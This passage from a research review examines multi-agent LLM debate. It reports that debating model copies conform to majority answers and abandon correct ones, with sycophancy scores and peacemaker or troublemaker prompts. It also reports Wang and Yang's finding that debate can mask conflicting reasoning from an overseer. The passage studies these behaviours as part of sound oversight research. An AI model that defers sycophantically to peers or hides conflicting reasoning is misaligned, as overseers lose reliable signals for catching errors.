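Debate also left fewer problems with at least one correct answer than checking alone did. At the start, at least one of the ten Qwen copies solved 39.7% of the arithmetic problems. This rose to 70.3% after two rounds of checking alone, but only to 64.5% after two rounds of debate. For Llama, the figures were 54.7% after checking alone and 48.7% after debate. In MACA, the comparable figure rose after training, so consensus procedures don't always lower it.

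Another control suggests that the content of the discussion helped little. Some teams read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising. On arithmetic, the Qwen teams that did this scored 63.2%, higher than the teams that read about the problem at hand, perhaps because they picked up useful methods from the unrelated solutions. A single first answer was right 25.6% of the time, and most of the improvement over that came from revising and voting, without any need for the copies to discuss the problem.

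Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the results largely to sycophancy. In the final round, Qwen copies adopted the previous round's most common answer 73.4% of the time on arithmetic and 85.5% on multiple choice. "Sycophancy" is a little too strong, because the most common answer is often right and adopting it can be sensible. On arithmetic, Qwen copies that had just read their peers' answers corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 6.9% of their correct ones. They learned something from each other, but checking alone worked better. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. In a small test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, conformity was even higher, at 95.4%, so larger models may not solve the problem.

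### Sycophancy between debaters

Yao and colleagues tried to measure deference more directly, in debates between two or three debaters running Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mix of the two. GPT-5-mini read the exchanges and scored each debater from 0, for independent reasoning, to 100, for pure echoing. Debaters with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. However, the researchers had instructed GPT-5-mini to look for debaters who changed their answers to match others, so the two measures partly count the same events and the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

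Yao and colleagues then varied the debaters' sycophancy directly, which is a better test of cause and effect. They wrote eight sets of instructions, from a "troublemaker" who thinks independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first, and tried every combination for two debaters. On a test of everyday knowledge, two Qwen copies scored 82.0% when both were extreme peacemakers and 83.9% with the best combination. Debates between Qwen and Llama scored from 79.0% to 82.1%, and were most accurate when both were troublemakers. Across all their tests, the best groups often mixed the two roles. The largest difference was 5.9 points, so changing the instructions alone had a modest effect.

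Their "disagreement collapse rate" counts every debate in which at least one debater started with the correct answer and the group failed to end in unanimous agreement on it. This includes debates that end in continued disagreement, where an overseer would still see a warning, so it is not a rate of wrong consensus. For two Qwen copies on difficult exam questions, the rate was 62.7%, which can't be compared with the 23.9% in Wang and colleagues' debates.

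Adding a judge helped, mainly when there were two debaters. On the exam questions, two Qwen copies scored 66.6% without a judge and 71.1% with one, while three copies scored 72.1% without and 72.8% with. Some of the benefit may come from breaking ties, since two debaters can end up disagreeing but a judge always has to pick an answer. Instructions that made the judge more or less sycophantic had little effect.

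These judged debates only superficially resemble the ones Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed. The debaters had not been trained to win, and they were given the same cooperative prompt as the debaters without a judge. The judge was therefore reading a cooperative discussion in which neither side gained by exposing the other's mistakes.

### Matching answers with conflicting reasons

Even when debaters agree on an answer, an overseer can compare the reasons they give. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give an example in which three copies correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. The first explanation is that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, the second that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. At most one explanation can be right, but a vote would record three matching answers.

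To measure such conflicts, Wang and Yang split each written answer into steps and compared the steps of debaters who had voted for the majority answer. They used one program to flag contradictions and another to score how similar the steps were in meaning. They ran debates between three copies of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of about 500 medical questions.

| | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before debate | MedThink-Bench, after |
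|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged as contradictory | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Similarity of reasoning (1 = identical) | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Questions with no majority answer | 0.4% | 15.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

After debate, the debaters' reasoning contained fewer open contradictions but was also slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the "consistency illusion". They think that debaters under pressure to revise drop conflicting steps without replacing them with shared reasoning.

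Debate doesn't always produce consensus, however. The last row of the table shows that a standard debate often increased disagreement on these questions. This also affects the other two rows, which cover only questions on which at least two debaters still agreed. The excluded questions were probably harder and more likely to involve conflicting reasons. If Wang and Yang assume the worst about them, the contradiction rate rises after debate instead of falling, to 18.2% on MedQA and 18.8% on MedThink-Bench. It is therefore uncertain whether debate hides contradictions. The finding that it fails to bring the reasoning closer together holds up better, and a smaller test with a Llama model showed the same pattern more strongly.

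The similarity score is a rough measure. Three medically trained people rated 50 pairs of answers, and their ratings correlated with the score at only 0.31. The score also measures whether debaters reason alike, not whether they reason well. Two debaters who share a misconception would score highly, and two with different but compatible arguments would score lower, although an overseer might find the second pair more convincing.

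Wang and Yang then instructed each debater to state specific claims, support each with a medical fact, and say whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. The share of MedQA questions with no majority after debate fell to 0.4%, and similarity rose to 0.912. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in standard debate on both sets of questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra similarity comes from the shared format, though most of it remained after they removed the format's labels.

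The most useful change for an overseer may be that contradictions became easier to see. On MedQA, 9.8% of the compared steps were contradictory after structured debates, versus 3.5% after ordinary ones. Wang and Yang also examined 50 correct answers from each kind of debate, choosing those with the least similar reasoning. Debaters had relied on conflicting facts in 12 of the structured cases and 2 of the ordinary ones. Wang and Yang attribute the increase to the structured format, which brings out conflicts that vague prose would hide.
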